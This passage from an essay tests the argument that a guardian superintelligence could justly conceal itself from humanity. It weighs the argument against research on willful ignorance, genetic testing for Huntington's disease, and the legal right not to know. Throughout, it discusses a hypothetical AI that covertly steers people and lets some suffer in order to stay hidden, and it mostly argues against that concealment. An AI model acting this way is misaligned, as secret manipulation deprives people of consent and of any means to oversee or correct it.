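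tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, reached a similar conclusion by following the same people through several kinds of choice. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 23% stayed ignorant. When they chose between a fair and an efficient split for two charities, 20% did, and when one option was simply better, 13% did. Of the refusals where their own money was at stake, a third came from people who stayed ignorant in all three situations, which looks like inattention. Another 19% came from people who avoided the information only when they would have had to make a trade-off. About 21% fitted the full pattern of excuse-making, in which a person is generous when they know the consequences, selfish when they can avoid knowing, and curious whenever their own money is not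 involved. These labels are inferences from behaviour, and the researchers did not measure anyone's motives directly.

Medical studies have a similar problem. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of people at high risk of HIV, in which 18% of those tested did not return for the result. Only 23% of those who didn't return said they stayed away out of fear.

This criticism affects some of the evidence for step 1 more than the rest. The interviewers in Germany and Spain asked people directly whether they wanted to know, so those answers are less likely to reflect inattention. But if people stop refusing once they are asked clearly, their refusal would not survive full information, and steps 3 and 4 can't rely on it.

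### Impartiality and self-discipline

People sometimes avoid information because they expect to use it badly, contrary to the assumption that they can set it aside. US courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury, and politicians put their investments in blind trusts so that they cannot favour their own holdings. Golman and colleagues give the example of a speaker who avoids watching a video of an earlier talk for fear of losing confidence before the next one. Grossman and Hua mention experiments in which a few people avoided learning their own payoffs to commit themselves to being generous. Trimmer and colleagues imagine a young academic who might do better not to notice that all the professors are of the opposite sex, because noticing could make them doubt their chances, give up and therefore fail.

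### Which motives could apply to a guardian

The desire for suspense does not justify concealing a guardian permanently. The football fan sees how the match ends, and the parents meet their baby, but people under such a guardian would never get the revelation that makes waiting worthwhile. The desire for suspense could support temporary concealment, but only for people who would still be alive when the guardian revealed itself.

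Regret theory doesn't apply well either. It covers choices where people later find out what they passed up, and they wouldn't find out if the guardian stayed hidden. Courts withhold some evidence from jurors to keep them impartial, but jurors know that this may happen and why, and they are judging somebody else's case. The public has no such task that knowing about a guardian would spoil.

Dread could lead people to prefer not knowing about the guardian, since many would find it frightening that something far more powerful was watching and steering them. But the endorsement claim concerns an informed public, who would know that the guardian was benevolent and was preventing disasters such as nuclear war, so the news would be partly good. In Kőszegi's model, patients don't avoid news about illnesses they know to be fully treatable, and people who trusted the guardian would be in a somewhat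 similar position.

The wish to escape responsibility could also give people a reason either to avoid knowing about a guardian or to want to know. In Tegmark's scenario, the guardian lets some people suffer so that it can stay hidden. Anyone who knew this might feel obliged to demand that it reveal itself and help them, and could avoid the obligation by not finding out. That would be the $6 choice on a much larger scale, because people would keep a clear conscience while the victims went on suffering. But people who think that humans alone must prevent nuclear war, and who find that responsibility heavy, would have a reason to want to know, because knowing about a guardian would ease it.

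Protecting a sense of agency is the most promising motive for someone defending concealment, because more information about the guardian would not remove the concern. The more capable and benevolent people believed the guardian to be, the less their own efforts would seem to matter, as happens to the subjects of Tegmark's benevolent dictator. The closest parallel in the research on ignorance is the young academic who is better off not knowing the odds, but that case is hypothetical. None of the experiments described here measured whether people would give up information to protect their sense of agency.

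This motive also differs from the more defensible kind of medical refusal. The woman who declines a test can know that her risk is 50%, and her peace of mind does not depend on a false belief. The guardian protects people's sense of agency by letting them believe, falsely, that human choices alone decide how things turn out. People could not knowingly ask for that belief, because anyone who asked in advance not to be told about a guardian would already accept that one might exist, and would have to live with the doubt.

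## What people at genetic risk do when a test is offered

Step 3 of the argument is that people who don't want to know would still not want to know if they were fully informed. Huntington's disease provides a fairly direct check of this, because many people at risk have watched a parent live with the disease, and a reliable genetic test has existed for over 30 years.

### Huntington's disease and its test

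Huntington's disease comes from a fault in a single gene, in which the DNA sequence CAG repeats too many times. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50 and include involuntary movements, cognitive decline and psychiatric disturbance. Death follows about 20 years after they start. One faulty copy is enough to cause the disease, so each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. As *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease* explains, anyone with more than 39 repeats will develop the disease if they live long enough, and anyone with a normal number will not. A blood test has been able to count the repeats since 1993.

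Doctors can treat some symptoms of Huntington's disease, but they have no cure and no approved way to slow it. According to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, American regulators plan to decide by 1 May 2027 whether to approve a gene therapy designed to slow the disease. Until now, people who tested positive could use the result to plan their lives but not to change the course of the illness.

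### From wanting the test to taking it

In an early questionnaire, 63% of 155 people at 50% risk of Huntington's disease said they would take a predictive test even if no treatment was available. But Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, estimated from the anonymous records of all 23 British testing centres that only 17.4% of adults at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014.

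The number of tests is well documented, at about 8,400 after an adjustment for missing records, but the number of people at risk is harder to establish. Baig and colleagues arrived at roughly 48,000 by multiplying the estimated number of people with the disease by 4.2 to get the number at 50% risk, then adding those who became eligible during the study. With other plausible assumptions, uptake ranges from 13.7% to 26.8%.

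Many older estimates left out the people who became eligible later, which made uptake look higher than it was. The table shows the estimates that Baig and colleagues compare.

| Population | Period | Estimated uptake | Counts people who became eligible later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1993–1999 | 5% | no |
| Greece | 1995–2008 | 8.6% | no |
| Montreal | 1994–2008 | 9.2% | no |
| Northern Ireland | 1990–2009 | 14.4–14.6% | yes |
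| Victoria, Australia | 1996–2003 | 15.4% | yes |
| United Kingdom | 1994–2014 | 17.4% | yes |
| Canada | 1987–2000 | 18% | no |
| Netherlands | 1987–1997 | 24% | no |
| Slovenia | 1997–2007 | 44.7% | no |

The Slovenian figure is unusually high largely because the researchers divided the number of tests by the number of at-risk people they had identified from registries and medical records, so everyone they missed raised the percentage. The three estimates that used the corrected method range from 14% to 18%.

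Uptake normally means the share of people offered a test who accept it, but not all 48,000 people in the British estimate were offered one, so the remaining 80% or more did not all refuse. Some may not have known that a relative had the disease. Others may have been put off by the travel, time away from work or counselling that clinics require. Wexler (1992), in *The Tiresias Complex*, thought that demand might rise once a direct test replaced the older method, which needed blood from many relatives. But in Britain, the average number of tests per year fell from 535 in 1994–1998 to 362 in 1999–2014, although the early figure probably includes people who had been waiting for the direct test.

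Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019) says that as many as 90% of people who have a parent with Huntington's choose not to be tested. Physician's Weekly reported that in the underlying study, 66% of those who declined cited the lack of an effective treatment, and 66% cited being unable to undo the knowledge. Fewer, about 40%, mentioned the length or burden of the process.

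People who worry that they can't unlearn a test result have as much reason to wait as to refuse. They can decline the test this year to keep the option of taking it later, but concealing a guardian superintelligence would not preserve that choice.

### What untested people believe

*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) reports on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew about their family history and had not taken the genetic test when they enrolled. Only about 7% took it over the next ten years, even though the laboratory fee was $200 to $300 and insurance would have covered it.

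At regular visits, an investigator examined each participant for signs of the disease, and the participants estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Those with few signs put it at about 40% on average, not far below the true figure of roughly 50%. But as the signs grew stronger and the true probability approached 100%, the average estimate rose to only just over 50%. Among untested people whose signs the investigators considered unequivocal, 11% said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

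Untested people's behaviour was similarly optimistic. They mostly behaved like people who knew they did not carry the gene, even when their own risk was above 90%. If they had acted on their odds, they would have fallen somewhere between that group and people who knew they carried it. Known carriers were more than twice as likely to retire as known non-carriers, and the two groups also differed in how often they divorced, became pregnant or made major changes to their finances and recreation.

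Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which untested people can choose what to believe, but must then act on that belief. Let *p* be a person's true probability of carrying the gene and *δ* the weight they give to anticipatory utility. Being healthy and planning for it is worth 1, being ill and planning for it is worth 0, and being ill after planning for good health costs Ω. An untested person who believes they are healthy gets

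*δ* + (1 − *p*) − *p*Ω

The first term is the pleasure of looking forward to a healthy life, and the rest is what they can really expect. With a test that costs *C*, they plan correctly but can look forward to good health only if the result is good, so they get

(1 + *δ*)(1 − *p*) − *C*

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the value of the test:

*V* = *p*(Ω − *δ*) − *C*

This holds until the risk is fairly high, at which point the person stops acting as if they were healthy. Suppose Ω is 0.5, *δ* is 0.4 and *C* is 0.06. At a risk of 50%, the test is worth −0.01, so the person declines it. At 75%, it is worth +0.015, so they accept. If *δ* is larger than Ω, they never want the test. The model therefore explains why participants were more likely to test as their signs grew stronger, even though there was no cure to make an early diagnosis more useful.

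In this model, declining is not a mistake, because the comfort can be worth more than the better planning. But full information would end this kind of self-deception, so it gives little support to step 3. The participants also lacked some relevant information, because the investigators did not tell them what the examinations had found. The better evidence for step 3 comes from people with few signs, who estimated their risk fairly accurately and still mostly declined.

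Some of the optimism may be a symptom of the disease. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages brain regions involved in noticing one's own impairments. Patients can judge other people's abilities accurately while overrating their own. In one study they cite, half of the known carriers who developed visible symptoms did not notice them at first. Impaired awareness would explain why participants with the most visible signs were the most likely to say they had no chance of carrying the gene, which the model can't explain. It also makes this group's false beliefs a poor guide to what healthy people would believe about anything else, including a guardian.

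### When the result is useful

People also refuse genetic testing less often when they can use the result, although the figures depend heavily on who is counted. Oster and colleagues cite testing rates of around 60% for breast and ovarian cancer and 40% for colon cancer among people with a family history. For Alzheimer's disease, only 25% of the people researchers contacted were interested in testing.

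*The impact of an interventional counselling procedure in families* followed 20 families with a BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Of 172 relatives who might have inherited their family's mutation, 89 took part in the counselling study and 59 declined. In the second phase, 28 relatives joined after a letter. Another 14 joined only after a phone call as well, and would have looked like refusers if the researchers had stopped at the letter.

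*Uptake of genetic counseling, genetic testing and surveillance in hereditary malignant melanoma* covered Norwegian families with a mutation that raises the risk of skin cancer. Of the 128 relatives offered a test, 126 (98%) accepted. But all of them had contacted the clinic themselves, so the result is little evidence about relatives who stayed away. Comparing it with the 17.4% for Huntington's disease in Britain would be misleading, because the British figure is calculated from everyone at risk.

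Secondary findings are results that researchers or doctors look for beyond the original reason for testing, such as a cancer risk when they sequence someone's DNA to study heart disease. People who agree to receive these findings usually have no particular illness in mind, so their decision is closer to a general policy on whether to be told about genetic risks.

The latest figures from Viking Genes, a research project on people with ancestry in Scotland's northern and western islands, show how much the way people are asked can matter. Kerr, Klaric and colleagues (2025), in *Actionable genetic variants in 4,198 Scottish participants*, report that 6,054 of 6,178 recruits to one of its newer studies, or 98%, chose to receive results that doctors could act on. They were asked when they joined and could say yes on the form they were already filling in.

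Participants in the project's two older studies had no such option when they joined. In 2023, 8 to 18 years later, the researchers wrote to ask whether they wanted these results. The researchers found 117 people with variants that might matter to them or their families. Only two of these people said no, but 33 never replied. Eight had died without their next of kin asking for the result, and clinicians decided not to return the findings for ten. The project sent letters about the results for the other 64, one of them to a next of kin, and not all of the recipients then contacted the health service.

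It is hard to know what the 33 people wanted. Kerr and colleagues think the long gap since recruitment probably explains the silence, and some of the letters may have gone unread. The wish not to know would look common even for treatable conditions if every non-reply counted as a refusal, but it would almost disappear if only explicit answers counted. Kerr and colleagues also mention that these island communities have a lot of trust in scientific research, so 98% may be too high for other populations.

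Vears, Minion and colleagues (2021) reviewed 221 studies in *Return of individual research results from genomic research* and also found very strong interest in receiving results, especially those that could change a person's medical care. But 58% of the studies asked about hypothetical situations, and the experience with Huntington's disease gives some reason to discount answers to such questions.

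### How people feel after a bad result

If people decline testing because they expect bad news to be unbearable, it matters whether they are right. Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 people in a Canadian testing programme for a year. The test raised the estimated risk for 37 and lowered it for 58. For the other 40 the risk stayed the same, because the test was uninformative or they chose not to take it. Participants filled in standard questionnaires about distress, depression and well-being before testing and at intervals afterwards.

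People with good results felt less distressed than before. Those with bad results were, on average, no worse off than before, and their distress and depression declined slightly over the year. At 12 months, both groups were less depressed and reported greater well-being than the people whose risk had not changed. Uncertainty may therefore have been harder to live with than bad news, at least for people who had wanted an answer.

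The result is limited because the participants had chosen to enter a testing programme, with counselling, and probably expected to cope. People who stay away may do so because they know they would cope badly. The study also used the older test, which gave most people a revised probability instead of a definite answer. A few participants may have suffered badly even though the average outcome was good.

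The REVEAL trial, reported in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009), dealt with part of this problem by assigning people at random. The participants were 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's. Some learned whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease, and the others did not. Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or distress about the test. Carriers who learned their result also did not differ significantly from the group that was told nothing, although they were more distressed about the test than people who learned they did not carry the variant.

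Random assignment makes the two groups comparable with each other, but not with people who would never have joined the trial. Everyone in it was willing to learn the result, and the researchers excluded people with severe anxiety or depression. The variant also raises the risk of Alzheimer's without making it certain, so the news was milder than a positive result on a Huntington's test.

Neither study directly shows that people overestimate how much a bad result will hurt, because neither compares predictions with later feelings. Sieff, Dawes and Loewenstein (1999) did so in *Anticipated versus Actual Reaction to HIV Test Results*. People awaiting an HIV test result expected to feel worse after a positive one than people who had tested positive actually felt some weeks later. Vears and colleagues also found a lack of evidence that receiving genetic research results causes significant and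 lasting psychological harm.

Overestimation probably explains some refusals, but there are reasons not to assume it explains them all. *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* observes that researchers know relatively little about the well-being of people who stay untested, partly because these people have little contact with health services. Knowing can also bring new worries. *Exploring mutation carriers' preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* notes that carriers still don't know when the disease will start or how fast it will progress. And in the study of symptom awareness that Klinowski and Paulsen cite, people who had not noticed their symptoms were less likely to report depression than people who had. The disease itself could explain the difference, but the finding is also compatible with ignorance protecting some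 people.

### What a stated wish can predict

More people said in surveys that they wanted to be tested for Huntington's disease than later took the test. The surveys may have erred almost entirely in that direction. *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, which plans research on testing for a bone disease, cites earlier findings that some people who intended to take the Huntington's test did not, and that nobody took it without having intended to. If that pattern is general, a stated refusal is more reliable than a stated wish to know. This would help the defender of concealment, because the surveys behind step 1 would understate how many people prefer ignorance.

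But a refusal that holds for a few years may not be permanent. In Oster and colleagues' study, people tended to take the test after new signs appeared, and 30% of those with acknowledged symptoms had taken it. In another group they describe, 75% of previously untested people chose to confirm the diagnosis genetically once they noticed symptoms. Many of these people would have truthfully said in an earlier survey that they didn't want to know, then later changed their minds. An effective treatment might change even more minds.

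People's present wishes can therefore be a poor guide to their later choices. People who say they want an answer may never seek it, and people who avoid it may want it once their circumstances change. The endorsement claim requires a harder forecast, because it concerns what people would want after learning things they have never had to consider. A survey could record how people feel about a guardian today, but to predict their informed view, researchers would also need to know how that feeling changes as people learn more, come to trust or distrust the guardian, or find that they could act on the knowledge.

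People at risk of Huntington's disease can understand well what is at stake and still not want to know whether they will develop it. Many people with few symptoms knew that their risk was about 50% and still went years without taking the test. They could change their minds later, and their siblings were still free to be tested.

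## The right not to know in law, and its critics

Step 4 of the argument extends a doctor's duty of silence to a guardian superintelligence. Whether the duty applies there depends on who holds the right not to know, what the right covers and how well it withstands criticism.

### What the legal texts require

Article 10(2) of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health, but also provides that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". States that have joined the convention must give effect to it in their own law. The European Court of Human Rights counted 29 such states in a 2021 decision. Germany and the United Kingdom were not among them.

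Article 5(c) of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) covers only genetic results. UNESCO's members adopted the declaration unanimously, but UNESCO describes it as non-binding.

Germany has a detailed statute, the Bundestag's *Human Genetic Examination Act* (2009), usually called the Genetic Diagnostics Act. It came into force in February 2010, according to *Predictive Genetic Testing*, a guide from the German bioethics reference centre DRZE. A doctor needs written consent before a genetic test, and as part of that consent the patient decides whether to hear the result or have it destroyed. Section 9, in the text published by gesetze.legal, also requires the doctor to tell patients beforehand that they have a right not to know. Nobody may disadvantage a person for taking or refusing a test.

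| | Council of Europe convention | UNESCO declaration | German Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | every individual | every individual | the person tested |
| Information covered | information collected about that person's health | results of that person's genetic examination, and their consequences | that person's genetic test results |
| Duty on others | observe a wish not to be informed | respect the person's decision | explain the right, then withhold or destroy the result if asked |
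| Limits | laws may restrict the right in the patient's interests, or for public safety, crime prevention, public health or the rights of others | none in Article 5(c) itself | the Act excludes research, criminal procedure and infection control |

All three texts protect a person's wishes about their own results. A paper on the key points of the German law, published by Gesundheitsindustrie BW, describes a right not to know one's own genetic findings. None of these provisions gives a person a say in what other people may learn about themselves, and none covers facts about the world at large.

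The right also doesn't remove the need for consent. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the convention gives the example of a patient who agrees to have a cyst removed but does not want to know what kind it is. Her consent is valid, but the surgeon still has to ask for it. By analogy, even if people had a right not to hear about a guardian, the guardian would still need their agreement before intervening in their lives, which it could not ask for while hidden.

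The exceptions are broad. The *Explanatory Report* suggests that a doctor might override a patient's wish not to know about a predisposition if knowing is the only way for the patient to take effective preventive measures. National law may also let a doctor speak when silence would endanger someone else, for example because the patient has a transmissible disease. These exceptions fit the evidence that people refuse information less often when they can use it. They are also a problem for defenders of concealment, because they would allow someone to tell people about a guardian whenever the knowledge might protect them or others.

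### The case against a right to ignorance

Defenders of the right, such as the legal scholar Roberto Andorno, usually base it on autonomy, a person's capacity to direct their own life. The philosopher John Harris and the lawyer Kirsty Keywood argue that autonomy can't support it. *The relative importance of undesirable truths* (Bortolotti 2012) quotes passages in which they distinguish autonomy from liberty. They argue that a doctor who gives a patient unwanted but reliable health news may violate the patient's liberty, but not their autonomy, because the patient needs the news to make autonomous decisions. For example, people who expect to live another twenty-five years but have only five will choose the wrong priorities, and some of their plans will be self-defeating.

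Dive (2021) explains in *From a Right to a Preference* that Harris and Keywood accept some choices that restrict later choices as autonomous, such as joining the army or a religious order. Their problem case is a patient whose blood a laboratory has tested for HIV by mistake, so that the doctor knows the patient is infected. The patient wants to keep having unprotected sex with several partners, does not want to harm them, and does not want to know the result. If the doctor says nothing, the patient's ignorance will frustrate one of the patient's strongest wishes.

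The philosopher Rosamond Rhodes compares refusing genetic information to driving blindfolded. She argues that if autonomy gives people the right to determine their own course, it cannot also give them the right not to. Following Kant, she treats self-government as a duty as well as an entitlement. She thinks people have a particular duty to their families to learn genetic information, because relatives share genes.

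An earlier critic, David Ost, argued that refusing information is irrational, that autonomy requires rationality, and that only autonomous people have rights. It would follow that someone who refuses information has no right to refuse it. His first premise is weak, since someone at risk of Huntington's disease may reasonably decide that the distress of a test would outweigh its usefulness for planning. Harris and Keywood's argument is harder to dismiss because they can accept that this decision is reasonable and still deny that ignorance makes the person's later decisions more autonomous.

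If these critics are right, step 4 loses its main precedent. A guardian that concealed itself would also be an extreme case of what they object to, since it would withhold a fact that is relevant to almost every plan people make for humanity's future.

### Whose choices are they?

Bortolotti agrees that information helps people make plans that work, but denies that genetic information is necessary for autonomy. She focuses on self-authorship, which means setting goals and making choices that fit one's own beliefs, desires and values. In one example, a woman called Gina wants to become a mother and does not know that she is infertile. Her plan is less likely to succeed, but it is still her own. In another version, Gina plans to have children because everyone around her expects it, and she hasn't noticed that she has no strong desire for them. This ignorance does undermine her autonomy, because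 the plan does not reflect what she wants.

Bortolotti likens not knowing a Huntington's result to not knowing about the infertility. People who decline the test can still choose goals they care about, although they may fail to prepare for the illness. People don't normally know when they will die, so if autonomy required that knowledge, hardly anyone would be autonomous.

This seems a good answer for the person who declines a Huntington's test, but a weaker one for the patient with HIV, whose ignorance leads them to act against their own values. Bortolotti herself says that people who learn about a hidden bias, such as a tendency to reject overweight job applicants, can make decisions that better fit their values. Learning about the infection would similarly help a patient who doesn't want to harm anyone. The partners' safety is a strong reason to tell the patient in any case.

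Bortolotti's reply also gives little help to someone defending a hidden guardian. She argues that self-authorship may require people to know which external factors shape their attitudes. If Tegmark's protector god nudged people without their noticing, they would resemble the Gina who mistakes other people's expectations for her own wishes. Bortolotti's defence of genetic ignorance is therefore close to an argument for disclosing the guardian. She also doesn't defend a legal right not to know. She claims only that appealing to autonomy is coherent, and she doesn't think a choice not to know should override every other moral consideration.

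### An obligation to know and a right not to be told

Rhodes assumes that someone with an obligation to seek genetic knowledge can have no right to remain ignorant. Davies (2020) rejects that assumption in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*. He argues that people have an obligation not to impose unreasonable and avoidable burdens on others. A patient in a publicly funded health system may breach this obligation by refusing information about a treatable condition, if the refusal leads to worse illness and more expensive care. Refusing information about an untreatable disease does not breach it in this way, because knowing would not reduce the cost of care. Nor does a refusal breach it when the patient has good enough reasons.

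But Davies thinks a patient can have an obligation to know and still have a right not to be told. In his view, doctors usually shouldn't enforce the obligation, because they often can't tell whether a refusal is reasonable and it isn't their job to make patients meet all their moral obligations. He compares such a patient to a man who hides his infertility from his wife while they try for a baby. The man is wrong to hide it, but he still has a right to his doctor's confidentiality.

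The right Davies defends binds only medical professionals, so a father who tells his son about a family disease does not violate it. It can also give way when others would suffer serious harm. Davies bases the right partly on people's claim that those with social and institutional power over them should respect their preferences about how they are treated. A guardian would have far more power than any doctor, so on this view people would have such a claim against it, and it would have to respect the wishes of those who wanted to know as well as those who did not.

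### A preference to be weighed

Dive objects to the word "right" itself. She draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between two kinds of right:

- *A* has a liberty to do something if and only if *A* has no duty not to do it.
- *A* has a claim that *B* do something if and only if *B* has a duty to *A* to do it.

Dive treats the right to know one's genome as a liberty, because people may look for the information but no particular clinician has to supply it. A right not to know would have to be a claim, since it is useless unless someone else has a duty to keep quiet. The right to know therefore does not imply a right not to know.

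Dive finds a similar gap in the philosopher Tuija Takala's defence of genetic ignorance. Takala argues that complete knowledge is impossible, so people should be free to choose what information they use, even if they choose foolishly. She concludes that nobody has a duty to know their genetic information, and infers that they have a right not to know it. Dive replies that this inference is invalid because the absence of a duty to know doesn't establish a right to ignorance, even though such a duty would rule that right out.

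Dive's account of the right to know fits the Council of Europe's convention poorly, because if people are entitled to information already collected about them, whoever holds it presumably has a duty to hand it over. But she is writing about moral rights rather than legal ones, and she is right that a freedom not to look does not by itself oblige anyone else to be silent. Step 4 has a larger gap of the same kind. Even if *A* has a claim to *B*'s silence, the claim concerns what *B* says to *A* and does not permit *B* to hide anything from *C*.

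Dive would treat a refusal as a preference for clinicians to weigh against the patient's other interests and those of the family. Clinicians would usually respect it, but might override it if the information strongly predicted a disease and there were reasonable, affordable ways to prevent it. She thinks few if any current test results meet that standard.

Mirshekari and Zargari (2025), in *Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know*, set out an argument for giving refusals more weight. The law lets patients refuse treatment even when they will die without it, so it should surely let them refuse information. Dive answers that people who refuse treatment can know what they are turning down, while people who refuse genetic information may not know which disease they are at risk of or whether doctors could prevent it. This is a good objection to refusals of whole-genome sequencing, which might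 reveal almost anything. It is weaker for Huntington's disease, because people tested for it know what the result might show.

Dive and the legal texts may differ little in practice. Her conditions for overriding a refusal resemble the exception in the *Explanatory Report*, and Davies does not treat the right as absolute either. The endorsement claim is harder to defend if the wish not to know is treated as a preference, because it then has to be weighed against other people's wish to know.

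### When relatives disagree

Genetic results can make it impossible to satisfy everyone in a family. Bortolotti describes a father, Francis, and his son, George, who may both have inherited the Huntington's gene. George wants to be tested and Francis doesn't want to know.

Suppose Francis had an affected parent, so his risk is 50% and George's is 25%, and George could have inherited the gene only through him. If George tests positive, Francis must have the gene too. If George tests negative, Francis's risk falls only to one in three:

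(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

The numerator is the chance that Francis has the gene and did not pass it on. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that he doesn't have the gene, in which case George is certain to test negative. George's test therefore has a 25% chance of settling his father's status, and the result might be hard to keep from Francis.

The conflict is sharper for identical twins. Because they inherited the same gene, any clear result for a twin who wants to know is also a result for the twin who does not.

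Guidelines issued in 1994 by the International Huntington Association and the World Federation of Neurology ask clinics to take extreme care when a test would reveal information about someone who has not requested the test. They advise counsellors to look for a solution that both relatives can accept. Most of the patient organisations' representatives thought an adult child's right to know should take priority over the parent's right not to know when no such solution can be found. The same reasoning would probably favour the twin who wants the test, although the other twin has more to lose than Francis does.

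The *Explanatory Report* leaves national law to balance one person's right not to know against another's interest in being informed. UNESCO's 2003 declaration on human genetic data instead extends the right not to be informed about research results, where appropriate, to identified relatives whom the results may affect. A research team could therefore give one twin the result and avoid contacting the other. The twin who doesn't want to know can ask not to be told, but can't use this right to stop the other twin from being tested.

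### Two court cases

In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*, which the High Court in London decided in 2020, a woman sued because doctors had not told her that her father had Huntington's disease. He was detained in hospital after killing her mother, and he had refused to let his doctors tell his daughters. She was pregnant at the time. She learned of the diagnosis by accident after the birth, later tested positive, and argued that she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known.

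The judge held that St George's, where the daughter had taken part in family therapy with her father, had a duty to balance her interest in being told against his interest in confidentiality and the public interest in keeping medical information private. But the judge found that the trust had not breached this duty, because the decision to stay silent was reasonable. The judge also found that the daughter had not proved she would have had a termination if she had been told.

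A defender of concealment could point out that the court accepted professionals' silence about a fact that mattered greatly to the person kept unaware. But the father already knew his diagnosis, so his right was to keep it confidential, not to avoid knowing it. A guardian might likewise claim privacy about its own existence. Even then, the judgment suggests that anyone keeping such a secret must consider each affected person's interest in learning it, and a court could check whether they had.

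In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a case about an unwanted disclosure. A doctor, with his patient's agreement, had told the patient's former wife that the patient had Huntington's disease and that their two children might have inherited it. German law did not let her have the children tested because they were minors. She became depressed, could not work and sued the doctor.

The court rejected her claim. It recognised a right not to know one's own genetic make-up, but held that the doctor had not infringed hers, because the information was about her former husband's genes. It treated her distress at his illness and at her children's risk as part of the ordinary risks of life. The ruling is about as close as a court could come to the own-information reading, because her right did not cover facts about other people, even though the news harmed her and she may well have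 preferred not to hear it.

### When the law keeps someone else unaware

One rule in German law comes close to letting one person's right keep others ignorant. Section 15(2) of the Genetic Diagnostics Act bans prenatal tests for diseases that begin only after the age of 18. *Das Verbot der pränatalen Diagnostik spätmanifestierender Erkrankungen im deutschen Gendiagnostikgesetz*, a 2014 article, describes the ban as unique in the world at the time. According to a later article, *Die Rechte zukünftiger Kinder im Kontext pränataler Diagnostik*, the legislature justified it mainly by the rights of the growing child and the adult that child will become. The ban therefore prevents parents from finding out before birth whether their child will develop Huntington's disease, for the sake of a child who has not yet expressed any wish.

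This ban is a better precedent for step 4 than the ordinary right not to know, because it imposes ignorance without asking the person it is meant to protect. But the information is still about that person, and the parents can know about the disease, the test and the ban. The child can also choose to be tested as an adult, whereas people could never choose to learn about a permanently hidden guardian.

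The law sometimes lets doctors withhold information from patients who want it. Under Article 10(3) of the Council of Europe's convention, national law may restrict the right to know in exceptional cases, in the patient's interests. The *Explanatory Report* gives the example of a fatal prognosis that could seriously worsen the patient's condition if disclosed immediately. Duttge (2015), in *Rechtlich-normative Implikationen des Rechts auf Nichtwissen*, discusses a similar exception in Germany. It appears in the background materials to a 2013 law but not explicitly in the law's text, and Duttge criticises this lack of transparency.

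The exception for the doctor with the fatal prognosis rests on the harm that disclosure would do, not on a wish to remain ignorant. A defender of concealment might argue that it also covers a guardian, since the truth could harm the people the guardian protects, but the surveys of people's preferences don't support that argument. The exception also requires a judgement about a particular patient, under a law that the public can read and change. People could not set such legal limits on a guardian's silence unless they knew, or at least suspected, that it might exist.

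## When a person does not know there is anything to ask

The treaties on the right not to know protect people's wishes, but almost nobody has expressed a wish about a hidden guardian, because they would not know there was anything to ask. The closest medical case is a doctor who has a result that matters to someone who has never thought to ask for it. If the doctor may presume that this person would rather not be told, a defender of concealment could argue that a guardian may presume the same about people who don't know it exists.

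### Why asking gives something away

Suppose a clinic finds a harmful mutation in one patient, and the doctor realises that the patient's cousin may carry it too. The cousin has never been tested and doesn't know that the mutation runs in the family. The doctor could ask whether the cousin wants to know, but *Duty and not Discretion?*, a Progress Educational Trust article co-written by the legal scholar Graeme Laurie, explains that this doesn't work because asking reveals that there is something to know. The doctor would otherwise have no reason to ask. Even a cousin who says no can't go back to never having thought about it.

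How much a question reveals depends on who else gets it. Suppose doctors hold a worrying finding about a fraction *p* of people. They ask all of these people whether they want to know, and they also ask a fraction *q* of everyone else. The chance that there is a finding about someone who gets the question is then

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

If doctors ask only the people with findings, *q* is 0 and the chance is 100%. If they ask everyone, *q* is 1 and the chance stays at *p*, so no one can infer anything about a particular person from the question.

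Researchers at the genetic testing company 23andMe faced this problem when they wanted to interview customers with mutations in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 genes. Francke, Dijamco and colleagues (2013), in *Dealing with the unexpected*, report that they invited 136 carriers and 160 similar customers without the mutations, and told them all that they might or might not have a mutation. That precaution would not have been enough by itself, because 46% of those invited were carriers (136 of 296), compared with about 0.2% of customers in the whole database. To avoid giving anyone unexpected news, the researchers invited only people who had already looked at their BRCA results.

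Doctors sometimes try to limit what they reveal to relatives. The British Society for Genetic Medicine's *What do I need to know about the sharing of genetic information?* describes alerting relatives to a risk while keeping the patient's clinical details confidential. This protects the patient's privacy, but it doesn't help a cousin who would rather not have heard about the risk.

### Silence as the default

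In *The right not to know*, Andorno (2004) argues that doctors can't presume a person wants not to know. The person has to "activate" the right with an explicit choice. Patients normally have a right to learn about their own health, and Andorno thinks the right not to know can only be an exception. Hardly anyone has said that they don't want genetic information, so if doctors presumed they didn't want to know, the exception would apply to almost everyone. People also react to genetic news so differently that a doctor can't reliably guess what a particular person would want.

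Andorno thinks doctors should generally avoid approaching people who are not their patients, especially when no treatment exists. But he thinks a doctor who in good faith warns the cousin about a treatable risk does not violate the cousin's right not to know, because the cousin has never claimed that right.

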